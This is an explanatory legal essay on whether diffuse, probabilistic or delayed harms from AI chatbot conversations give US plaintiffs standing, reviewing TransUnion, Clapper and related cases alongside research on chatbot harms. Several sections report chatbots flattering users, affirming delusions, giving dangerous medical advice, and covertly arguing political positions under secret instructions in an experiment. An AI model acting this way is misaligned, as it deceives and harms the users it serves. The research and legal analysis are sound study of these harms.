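# Whether Diffuse and Probabilistic Harms from AI Conversations Can Count as Legal Injury

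## What must a person show before a court will hear a claim?

To sue in a United States federal court, a plaintiff (the person suing) must have standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies." If the plaintiff lacks standing, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. Standing matters for artificial intelligence because many harms people attribute to chatbots involve no physical injury or lost money, or have not happened yet.

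Three hypothetical users illustrate the range of cases. Ruth asks a chatbot whether she can take two of her medicines together. It wrongly answers yes, and she spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding. Owen gets the same answer and takes the same pills. He feels fine, but a month later he reads about the error and has panic attacks for the rest of the year. Nadia uses the same faulty model for her own health questions and has not yet come across a dangerous answer.

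Ruth has an injury that any court would recognize, and Owen's is psychological. Nadia has at most a probabilistic harm, which is a raised chance of an injury that may never happen. If the pills had damaged Owen's kidneys and a doctor found the damage only ten years later, lawyers would call it a delayed harm. The fault also does diffuse harm, spread thinly over many people. Suppose it adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a hospital stay for each of ten million users. About a hundred of them will end up in hospital, but nobody can say in advance which hundred.

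### The federal test

The usual statement of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials about projects that might threaten a listed species. Conservation groups sued after the government decided that this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion set out an "irreducible constitutional minimum" of three elements. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court ruling must be likely to remedy it. An injury in fact must be concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent.

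A particularized injury affects the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way". Ruth and Owen easily meet this requirement, but someone who has never used the chatbot and simply thinks it should not be on sale does not. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations who neither prescribed nor used the abortion drug mifepristone wanted the government to make it harder for others to obtain. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, because a plaintiff cannot be "a mere bystander". The Court also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. It accepted that perhaps nobody could, which would leave the matter to the political process.

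A large number of victims does not by itself prevent a court from hearing a claim. In a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that in a mass tort, a single wrong that injures many people, each victim still suffers individually. Ten million chatbot users could therefore each have a particularized injury, but those injuries may not be concrete.

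*Spokeo* separated the requirement that an injury be particularized from the requirement that it be concrete, meaning real and not abstract. Spokeo ran a website that assembled profiles of people from public databases. Its profile of Thomas Robins described a married, affluent man in his fifties with children, a job and a graduate degree. Robins said all of it was false and sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute that requires companies reporting on consumers to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. An appeals court let the case proceed because the profile was about Robins specifically. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this made the injury particularized but said the lower court had not asked whether it was also concrete. Intangible harms can be concrete, and judges look to history and the judgment of Congress to decide which ones are. Not every error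 qualifies, and Alito wrote that it was hard to see how publishing a wrong zip code, without more, could hurt anyone. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Robins had standing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have let him proceed at once because he was out of work and the profile made him look overqualified to employers.

The words "actual or imminent" concern when the injury happens. In *Lujan*, two members of the conservation groups swore that they had travelled to see endangered animals or their habitat and meant to go back, Joyce Kelly to the Nile and Amy Skilbred to Sri Lanka. When asked when she would return, Skilbred answered, "Not next year, I will say." The U.S. Supreme Court held that such "some day" intentions were not enough. It conceded that imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept", but required more immediacy where the plaintiff partly controls whether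 the injury happens. Nadia has this problem because she can stop asking the chatbot about her health, and a judge may want to know why she expects to be hurt if she already knows about the fault. A separate line of cases addresses how probable a future injury has to be.

Traceability is hardest to show when other people's choices stand between the defendant and the injury. The doctors in the mifepristone case argued that looser rules would lead to more complications and more emergency patients, leaving them less time for their other work. The Court found this chain of causation too speculative. Ruth's chain is short because she asked, got an answer and acted on it. The chain would be longer if a user hurt a stranger after months of conversation.

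Redressability depends on whether the court's order would help. The conservation groups in *Lujan* sued the Secretary of the Interior, but other agencies funded the overseas projects. Four justices thought an order against the Secretary might change nothing, because those agencies disputed that the Secretary's rule bound them. One agency had also supplied less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, so the project might have continued without it. A similar problem could arise with AI products, because one company often trains the model and another sells the app. An order against the seller may not fix a fault in the model.

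The plaintiff must prove each element, and the proof required increases as the case proceeds. General allegations may be enough in the complaint. At summary judgment, when a judge considers whether a trial is needed, the plaintiff must produce specific facts in sworn statements or other evidence. At trial, the evidence must support any disputed fact. A court can therefore allow a suit like Owen's to start and still dismiss it for lack of standing two years later.

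### Standing, a claim and the money

When people ask whether someone "can sue", they often combine three questions. The first is standing, which determines whether a federal court may hear the case. The second is whether the plaintiff has a cause of action, meaning a statute or judge-made rule that makes the defendant liable to this person for this conduct. If the plaintiff has both, the third question is the remedy, including how much money, if any, the defendant owes.

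Ruth's case shows that standing, liability and damages are separate questions. She has standing because physical injury is the clearest kind of concrete harm. She could still lose if a jury finds that the company took reasonable care, or if no law makes it liable for what its chatbot wrote. Even if she wins, the parties may dispute whether she should receive ten thousand dollars or a million for her hospital stay. News reports sometimes make a ruling that a plaintiff has standing sound like a bigger victory than it is.

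In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names of donors to a religious charity that counsels pregnant women against abortion. No court had yet forced the charity to comply, and the lower courts held that it had suffered no injury. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the demand was already injuring the charity by discouraging donations, so the charity could sue before the demand was enforced. The Court did not decide whether the demand was lawful.

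A person may also have a cause of action but lack standing to pursue it. As the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), "an injury in law is not an injury in fact." Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion gives the example of a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbor's land in violation of a federal statute. If Congress let anyone sue the factory for a fixed sum, the neighbor could do so in federal court, but a Hawaii resident unharmed by the pollution could not.

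### The case of the terrorist alerts

*TransUnion* is now the leading authority on concrete harm. *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* (Caldwell and Batalden, 2026) reports that federal courts had cited the decision more than 5,000 times within five years. The case is a useful comparison for AI because an automated system made the same mistake about thousands of people, most of whom never felt its effects.

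TransUnion is one of the three big American credit reporting agencies. In 2002 it began selling an extra service that checked consumers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, not birth dates or middle initials, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with somebody on the list.

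Sergio Ramirez was one of them. In February 2011 he went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez he was on a "terrorist list" and could not buy the car. His wife bought it in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy that left out the alert, then a second letter that mentioned the alert but omitted the required summary of his rights. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

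TransUnion had already lost a similar case. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, recounted how the company had confused Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, with a Sandra Cortes Quintero born in 1971. The jury awarded Cortez damages and added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices. Afterwards TransUnion started to require an exact match of names and changed "match" to "potential match" in its alerts, but it still did not compare birth dates.

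Ramirez sued in 2012 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Robins had. For a willful violation, the Act allows a consumer either actual damages or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, and punitive damages in either case. He represented a class of 8,185 people who had received similar letters over about seven months of 2011. The jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The total was more than $60 million, and an appeals court cut it to about $40 million.

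The two sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 class members, Ramirez included, to potential creditors during those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but there was no proof that anyone outside the company had seen it. Because of this difference, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the 1,853 had standing on the main claim, over careless procedures, and the 6,332 did not. The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in its handling of all 8,185.

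The majority reached this result by looking for a historical analogue. Physical and monetary harms don't need one, but an intangible harm generally counts if it has a close relationship to a harm that American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue over, such as damage to reputation, disclosure of private information or intrusion on privacy. The closest match for a false terrorist alert was defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court answered that the analogue need not be an exact duplicate, and that being labeled a potential terrorist is close enough to being labeled a terrorist. Defamation does, however, require that the statement reach a third person. Kavanaugh compared the unsent files to an insulting letter that its author keeps in a desk drawer, which he said harms no one.

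An AI model that would give a dangerous answer if someone asked the right question looks much like the letter in the drawer. If someone receives that answer and acts on it, the result may be an ordinary physical injury, as with Ruth, and no analogue is needed. Cases between these two are harder. If a chatbot changed a user's political beliefs, for example, the user would have to find an old legal wrong that resembles that experience, and none of the Court's examples is very close.

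Only Ramirez had standing for the class's two other claims, which concerned the defective mailings. Nobody had shown that any other member "so much as opened" the letters or would have acted differently if they had been complete. The federal government suggested that withholding required information was itself an injury. The Court disagreed, partly because the plaintiffs had complained only of receiving the information in the wrong format, and partly because they identified no bad consequence. Lower courts are still unsure how broadly this ruling applies. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) reported continuing confusion in suits over information that public-disclosure laws require the government to release. A statute that required chatbot makers to disclose something to users would raise a related problem.

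### Why risk did not support damages

The 6,332 also argued that even if nobody had seen the alerts, TransUnion could have sent them out at any time, and living under that risk was itself a harm. *Spokeo* seemed to support this argument, since the Court had said there that a "risk of real harm" can sometimes be concrete.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered by treating injunctions and damages separately. A plaintiff must show standing for each claim and each form of relief. A person who faces a future harm may ask for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. Damages compensate for harm that has already happened. The majority was persuaded by the argument that a plaintiff can sue over the resulting harm if the risk comes true, and otherwise has nothing to be compensated for. Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home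 a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. He agreed with TransUnion's lawyer that she would ordinarily have no reason to sue.

The plaintiffs pointed out that courts have long awarded damages for libel without proof of loss. The majority distinguished harm that has occurred but is hard to measure, as in libel, from harm that has not occurred.

The decision also had narrower grounds. The 6,332 had not proved that their reports were likely to be sent out, and nothing showed that they even knew about the alerts. Many would have learned of their "injury" only when they received a check compensating them for it. These grounds matter to anyone trying to get around the decision, because the Court allowed that exposure to a risk might support damages if the exposure itself causes a separate concrete harm. The opinion expressly left open whether distress like Owen's qualifies.

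Under this rule, Ruth can seek money for her week in hospital. But the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Lujan* that past exposure to illegal conduct does not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction, so if she has given up chatbots, she may be unable to ask a federal court to have the model fixed. Nadia, who still uses it, cannot get damages for the risk alone. She is better placed than Ruth to seek an injunction, but she would have to show that the danger to her personally is substantial, which looks very doubtful at 1 in 100,000. Of the ten million users, only the hundred or so who end up in hospital would clearly have standing to seek damages in a federal court, and only after they were injured.

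### Separation of powers, and the dissents

The majority reasoned that if Congress could give uninjured people the right to sue, almost anyone could sue almost any company over almost any breach of federal law. Under Article II, enforcing the law on behalf of the public is the job of the executive branch, which has to choose which cases to pursue and answers to voters for its choices. "Private plaintiffs are not accountable to the people," Kavanaugh wrote. He gave the example of a statute granting every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that pollutes anywhere. In the majority's view, an unharmed person who sues under such a law is doing the executive branch's job.

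Congress can let people sue over a real harm for which the older law gave no remedy, and courts owe its judgment respect. Justice Anthony Kennedy went further in a separate opinion in *Lujan*, writing that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. The *TransUnion* majority added that Congress "may not simply enact an injury into existence". A statute on chatbot harms would have to fit between those two statements, which do not mark the boundary very clearly.

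Thomas's dissent, which the Court's three liberal justices joined, relied mostly on history. When the Constitution was written, he argued, courts distinguished between rights that belong to an individual and duties owed to the whole community. A landowner could sue a trespasser without proving any damage, but a villager who complained that someone had overgrazed the common land had to show a loss of their own. Congress followed the same pattern in 1790, when it let copyright holders recover fixed sums without proof of monetary loss. The phrase "injury in fact" entered the Court's cases only in 1970. Thomas concluded that every class member could sue, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act creates duties to each particular consumer and each member's rights had been violated.

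The majority replied that the Court had little need to stress concrete injury before the twentieth century, because Congress rarely let uninjured people sue. This explains why the phrase appeared late but does less to explain the copyright statute, and Thomas seems to have the better historical argument. The majority's stronger point is that the dissent's approach would let Congress turn any public duty into millions of private ones by drafting it as a right of each citizen.

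Thomas also attacked the majority's treatment of risk. *Spokeo* was a suit for damages too, and the justices had sent it back so that the lower court could consider the degree of risk. Thomas reasoned that this would have been pointless if risk could never support damages. Nearly a quarter of the class had their alerts sent out within seven months. "If 25 percent is insufficient, then, pray tell, what percentage is?" he asked. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her own dissent that the majority had turned standing into "a tool of judicial aggrandizement", and asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. She accepted that an injury must be concrete but thought Congress was better than judges at recognizing one. She would override Congress's decision to allow a suit only if Congress could not reasonably have expected the suit to compensate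 or prevent harm.

The disagreement matters most where a statute gives individuals rights against AI companies. It would matter little to a user who sues for negligence, which already requires proof of actual damage. The decision also binds only federal courts. Thomas suggested in a footnote that TransUnion's victory might prove pyrrhic, because state courts do not have to follow Article III, even when they apply federal law. People in the position of the 6,332 might take the same federal claim to a state court, and the company could not move the case to a federal one.

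## What harms do AI conversations cause, and how often?

Before hearing a claim, a federal court asks whether the harm has already happened and, if not, how likely and how soon it is. The evidence on these questions is better for some chatbot harms than for others. Developers count conversations that show signs of a crisis, but the counts include many people who were already in trouble before the conversation. Experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change, but most measure small average changes over a few weeks. The evidence on the worst outcomes, suicide and psychosis, consists mostly of individual cases.

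*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, found growing evidence that chatbot use and emotional harm occur together, but little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. The report cites a 2026 survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and 14% said they use them for companionship or emotional support. With that many users, even a very rare harm would affect many people.

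### Suicidal crises and delusions

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The newsletter Platformer applied these shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent, 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Some people belong to more than one group.

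OpenAI does not seem to have published new percentages since October 2025, but its number of users has grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the October 2025 percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 signs of psychosis or mania.

These are rough estimates, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are in a real crisis, and that a detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 1,899 people, more than half of them wrongly, and miss 100 people in crisis.

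The figures also cover only what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after, so nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer. In deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%, but the company cautioned that such tests do not represent ordinary use. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported further progress the following August, so failure rates measured on older models may overstate the current problem.

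In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic looked for a broader kind of harm. It searched conversations on the website of its chatbot, Claude, for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of a person in a troubled relationship who asks whether their partner is manipulative. Claude could distort the person's view of reality by agreeing without asking any questions, and their actions by drafting an angry message that they send word for word.

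The researchers found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They found signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048%, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 a day with signs of distorted beliefs and 18,000 with signs of distorted actions. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's, which count people rather than conversations. The study's percentages also cover far more than mental illness, including mistaken beliefs about a partner that aren't delusions.

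The public evidence on clinical delusions is mostly journalism. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes chatbots affirming people's grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. According to JCOTS, the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. These cases show that severe outcomes sometimes follow heavy chatbot use, but they cannot establish a rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

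### Why a transcript does not settle the cause

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that in the fall of 2024 she was anxious and sleeping badly while she looked for work, and by Thanksgiving was using the word "depression". She later died. Her conversations record what she wrote and how ChatGPT replied, but they can't show what would have happened without it, including whether she would have told her therapist or anyone else.

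It is also hard to tell from statistics whether chatbots cause harm. People who are lonely or suicidal may turn to a chatbot because of how they feel, so heavy users would look worse off than other people even if chatbots had no effect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues in which people took up AI companions because they felt lonely, and continued use could then deepen the loneliness. It also cites evidence that chatbots designed for clinical use reduce depression and distress, although their long-term effects are uncertain. When a detector flags a conversation about suicide, the chatbot may have made the crisis worse, eased it or made no difference. Anthropic has explained that its own detector also picks up fictional scenarios about self-harm, so some flagged conversations involve no crisis.

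Researchers usually settle such questions with a randomized trial, which assigns treatments by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike. But no ethics board would let them give suicidal people a chatbot they expected to be dangerous, and trials of ordinary users are too small to detect rare outcomes. If a chatbot doubled the risk of some severe outcome from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trials described below each had between 183 and 3,160 participants in total. If they recorded no suicides, we would learn almost nothing about whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide.

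### Harmful advice

A transcript is much better evidence in a case like Ruth's, in which she took two medicines together on a chatbot's advice. The transcript shows which medicines the chatbot named, and a doctor can say whether the combination causes bleeding.

It is much harder to say how often this happens, because an estimate would need to cover how many people ask such questions, how often the answer is dangerously wrong, how often people follow it, and how often they are worse off as a result. There is some evidence that people follow the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported acting on its advice about their health, careers and relationships. But following advice is not an injury, and much of the advice may have been good.

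Developers usually don't see the injury happen. Ruth's hospital would record internal bleeding but might never learn that a chatbot was involved, and Ruth might not go back to the chatbot to complain. JCOTS notes that commercial chatbots lack independent incident reporting, which might otherwise connect the injury to the conversation. A single severe injury from harmful advice may therefore be fairly easy to trace, while the overall rate of such injuries remains unknown.

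### Loneliness, dependence and flattery

Randomized trials have produced more evidence about loneliness and attachment, which are common enough to measure in a few hundred or a few thousand people. Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small, enough to move a person from the middle of a group past about 4% of its members.

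*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 American ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to lose access to AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported meeting more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

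About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. If that explains the result, a useful chatbot can make people slightly lonelier by replacing these exchanges, even if it never gives a bad answer. A user harmed this way would have trouble identifying anything the developer did wrong. The trial is limited because participants knew which group they were in. They had also all been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may not resemble the users who depend on it most.

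An earlier trial seems to point the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, but a trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues measured. It also introduced people to a companion, whereas the later study took away a familiar tool.

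The way a chatbot behaves also matters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to make it friendlier or colder. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in getting to know the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Compared with the colder versions, the friendlier ones raised "separation distress", meaning sadness when the conversations ended, by 6 percentage points and reliance on the AI by 2.7 points. People also found the friendlier versions more engaging, but that lead fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

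Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health. The trial showed growing attachment but not illness, and people also become attached to a good television series and feel sad when it ends. To treat the attachment as an injury, a court would need some further consequence, such as lost sleep or neglected friendships.

Flattery also does measurable harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. Most of them discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. By the end, people with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Their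 preference for advice from friends and family over the AI's was also weaker, by 0.19 standard deviations, but they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

Both groups used an AI, so that comparison measures the effect of flattery. It may also soon be outdated. Anthropic reported in 2026 that when people asked for relationship advice, one new version of Claude flattered them about half as often as its predecessor did.

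Severe dependence differs from these average effects, and researchers do not yet measure it well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing questionnaires did not match young adults' own accounts of whether they depended on AI. People who felt dependent used chatbots more often than others, but their sessions were not significantly longer, which makes statistics about long sessions less reassuring. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. That group would not include a teenager who consults it forty times a day for a minute at a time. So far, the evidence that chatbots cause severe dependence consists mainly of correlations and individual accounts.

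### Changed opinions

Chatbots can change people's minds, but so far they seem to do it much better in an open argument than in passing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

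Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote, the covert chatbot shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from -1.6 to 3.7, so on that question alone the covert effect could be zero. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and some of it would probably fade. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks.

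The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those people resemble the members of the *TransUnion* class whose false terrorist alerts nobody outside the company saw. The arguments also did little to persuade the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations in that group, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

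This is good evidence of a small average effect on one fairly obscure issue. Covert persuasion could still be harmful, since a one-point shift could decide a close election. The people who lost the election would have a serious complaint, but any one voter would struggle to call the result a personal injury.

### Effects without an identifiable victim

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that covertly argues for basic income, and 400 of them would have supported it anyway. If the chatbot adds 1 percentage point, 410 will support it. A large enough experiment could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the chatbot created about ten new supporters, but could not identify them. Assuming the chatbot turned nobody against basic income, any particular supporter has a 10 in 410 (about 2.4%) chance of being one of them. Even if the effect were 21 points, about two-thirds of the 610 supporters would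 have held that view anyway.

Asking the supporters whether the chatbot persuaded them would not help much, because people are poor judges of why they believe things. The chatbot's records would show who received its arguments, but some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. Experiments compare groups because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot.

An average can also hide very different patterns of harm. If a chatbot raises average loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, everyone may be very slightly lonelier, or one person in twenty may be lonelier by two full standard deviations, a large increase, while the rest are unaffected. In the first case, many victims would have injuries so slight that they may not notice them. In the second, a few badly hurt people would be mixed in with others who are lonely because of a divorce or a move to a new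 city. Researchers can look for groups that react more strongly. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI helped people more if they had used ChatGPT for longer, but this does not identify the individuals who were harmed.

Most of these trials followed people for about a month, and the longest for about three months. They show that attachment can grow within weeks and that some effects outlast the experiment, but they were too short to show whether the effects build up over years or disappear. ChatGPT has been available only since 2022, so a harm that takes ten years to appear would not have shown up yet. By the time it did, the user would probably have tried several other chatbots, and the developer might have retired the model and deleted the conversations.

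## How likely must a future harm be?

A person whom a chatbot has not yet harmed can seek a federal injunction only if the future harm is likely enough. The U.S. Supreme Court has never set a percentage, and lower-court rulings are hard to reconcile. One federal appeals court accepted a 1-in-200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer as sufficient, while another rejected a claimed 33% chance of identity theft in the data-breach case *Beck v. McDonald* (2017).

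### "Certainly impending" or "substantial risk"

The strictest wording comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 law had made it easier for the government to intercept the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. The government could not target Americans under this law, but it might intercept their conversations with a target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued on the day the law was enacted. Their work required them to talk to people the government was probably watching, such as relatives of Guantánamo Bay prisoners.

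An appeals court let the plaintiffs proceed because it thought interception was reasonably likely. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Justice Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and listed five things that would all have to happen first. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other surveillance powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations among them.

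The probability of a chain like this falls quickly with each added step. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of following the one before, the whole chain has a 59% chance of happening. At 50% a step, it has a 3% chance. The justices did no such arithmetic. They were concerned about the number of steps, but they were also reluctant to guess how "independent decisionmakers", in this case officials and judges, would use their judgment.

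Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent looked at how the government and the surveillance court had behaved in the past. In 2011 the government made 1,676 applications to the court and withdrew two, and the court approved the rest. Under the older law, the government had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client. Breyer thought future interception was as likely as most things that common sense tells us will happen, and he seems to have been right about the likelihood. He also pointed out that courts often issue injunctions against events that are likely but not certain.

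Secrecy may explain the result in *Clapper* better than probability does. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (Bradley and Young, 2024) argues that the case should have little effect outside secret surveillance, although many courts cite it as the leading case on future harm. The plaintiffs did not know whether the government was listening to them, and the Court was not going to make the government tell them. Chatbot users know they have used a chatbot. If a developer had quietly tested a faulty version on some of them, its records would probably show which ones, and a plaintiff could demand those records during the lawsuit.

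A footnote in *Clapper* softens the rule. Alito conceded that the Court had not always required literal certainty and had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. He did not say whether that was a different standard, because he thought the plaintiffs met neither. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court joined "certainly impending" and "substantial risk" with an "or". An anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. It had already faced a complaint under that law and planned to make similar statements. The justices unanimously let it sue without waiting for a prosecution. As Bradley and Young point out, the Court seems to treat the two phrases as interchangeable.

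The Court applied the softer "substantial risk" wording strictly in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed online platforms to suppress their posts. To get an injunction, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would cause a platform to restrict them again in the near future. They failed to show this, because past restrictions were relevant only for "their predictive value" and the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Bradley and Young suggest that the plaintiffs might have avoided the problem by suing the platforms, whose decisions plainly affected them.

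The rule against guessing what third parties will do is less of an obstacle to a user who sues a chatbot's developer than to one who sues a government agency for failing to regulate that developer. To win against the agency, the user would have to predict what rule the agency would write, how developers would respond and whether the new models would behave better.

People who have already been injured can find it hard to show that they are likely to be injured again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. He could seek damages, but the Supreme Court held that he could not seek an injunction against chokeholds unless he was likely to be choked again. Lower courts disagree about how this applies to consumers. Bradley and Young describe a mother who sued over a pacifier that the maker had advertised as good for her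 son's teeth. A federal judge in Illinois let her seek damages but not an injunction, because she now knew that the claim was false and would not be deceived by it again. An appeals court in California has allowed such injunctions, reasoning that a buyer might trust the advertising again or avoid a product that had since improved. Ruth, who has already spent a week in hospital, would therefore have a better chance of getting an injunction in California.

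### A 1-in-200,000 risk of cancer

The best-known decision accepting a very small risk is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. An international treaty banned the chemical but allowed exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the agency's exemptions for 2005 were too generous. The group's expert expected the extra 16.8 million pounds of methyl bromide to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

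The judges first dismissed the case because the annual risk to NRDC's members was trivial. They changed their minds after the agency's own expert explained that annual figures were impractical for describing this risk and lifetime figures were more appropriate. The chemical industry estimated a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the exemptions at about 1 in 200,000, and the agency estimated it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer as a result, and held that this was enough.

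Even on the industry's estimate, there was roughly a 92% chance that at least one member would get cancer because of the exemptions, though any particular member had a 99.9995% chance of avoiding it. The result depended on measuring the risk over a lifetime and considering the members together. The judges said that the risk was sufficient "even if a quantitative approach is appropriate", but expressed no opinion on whether it was. NRDC still lost the case, because the international decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

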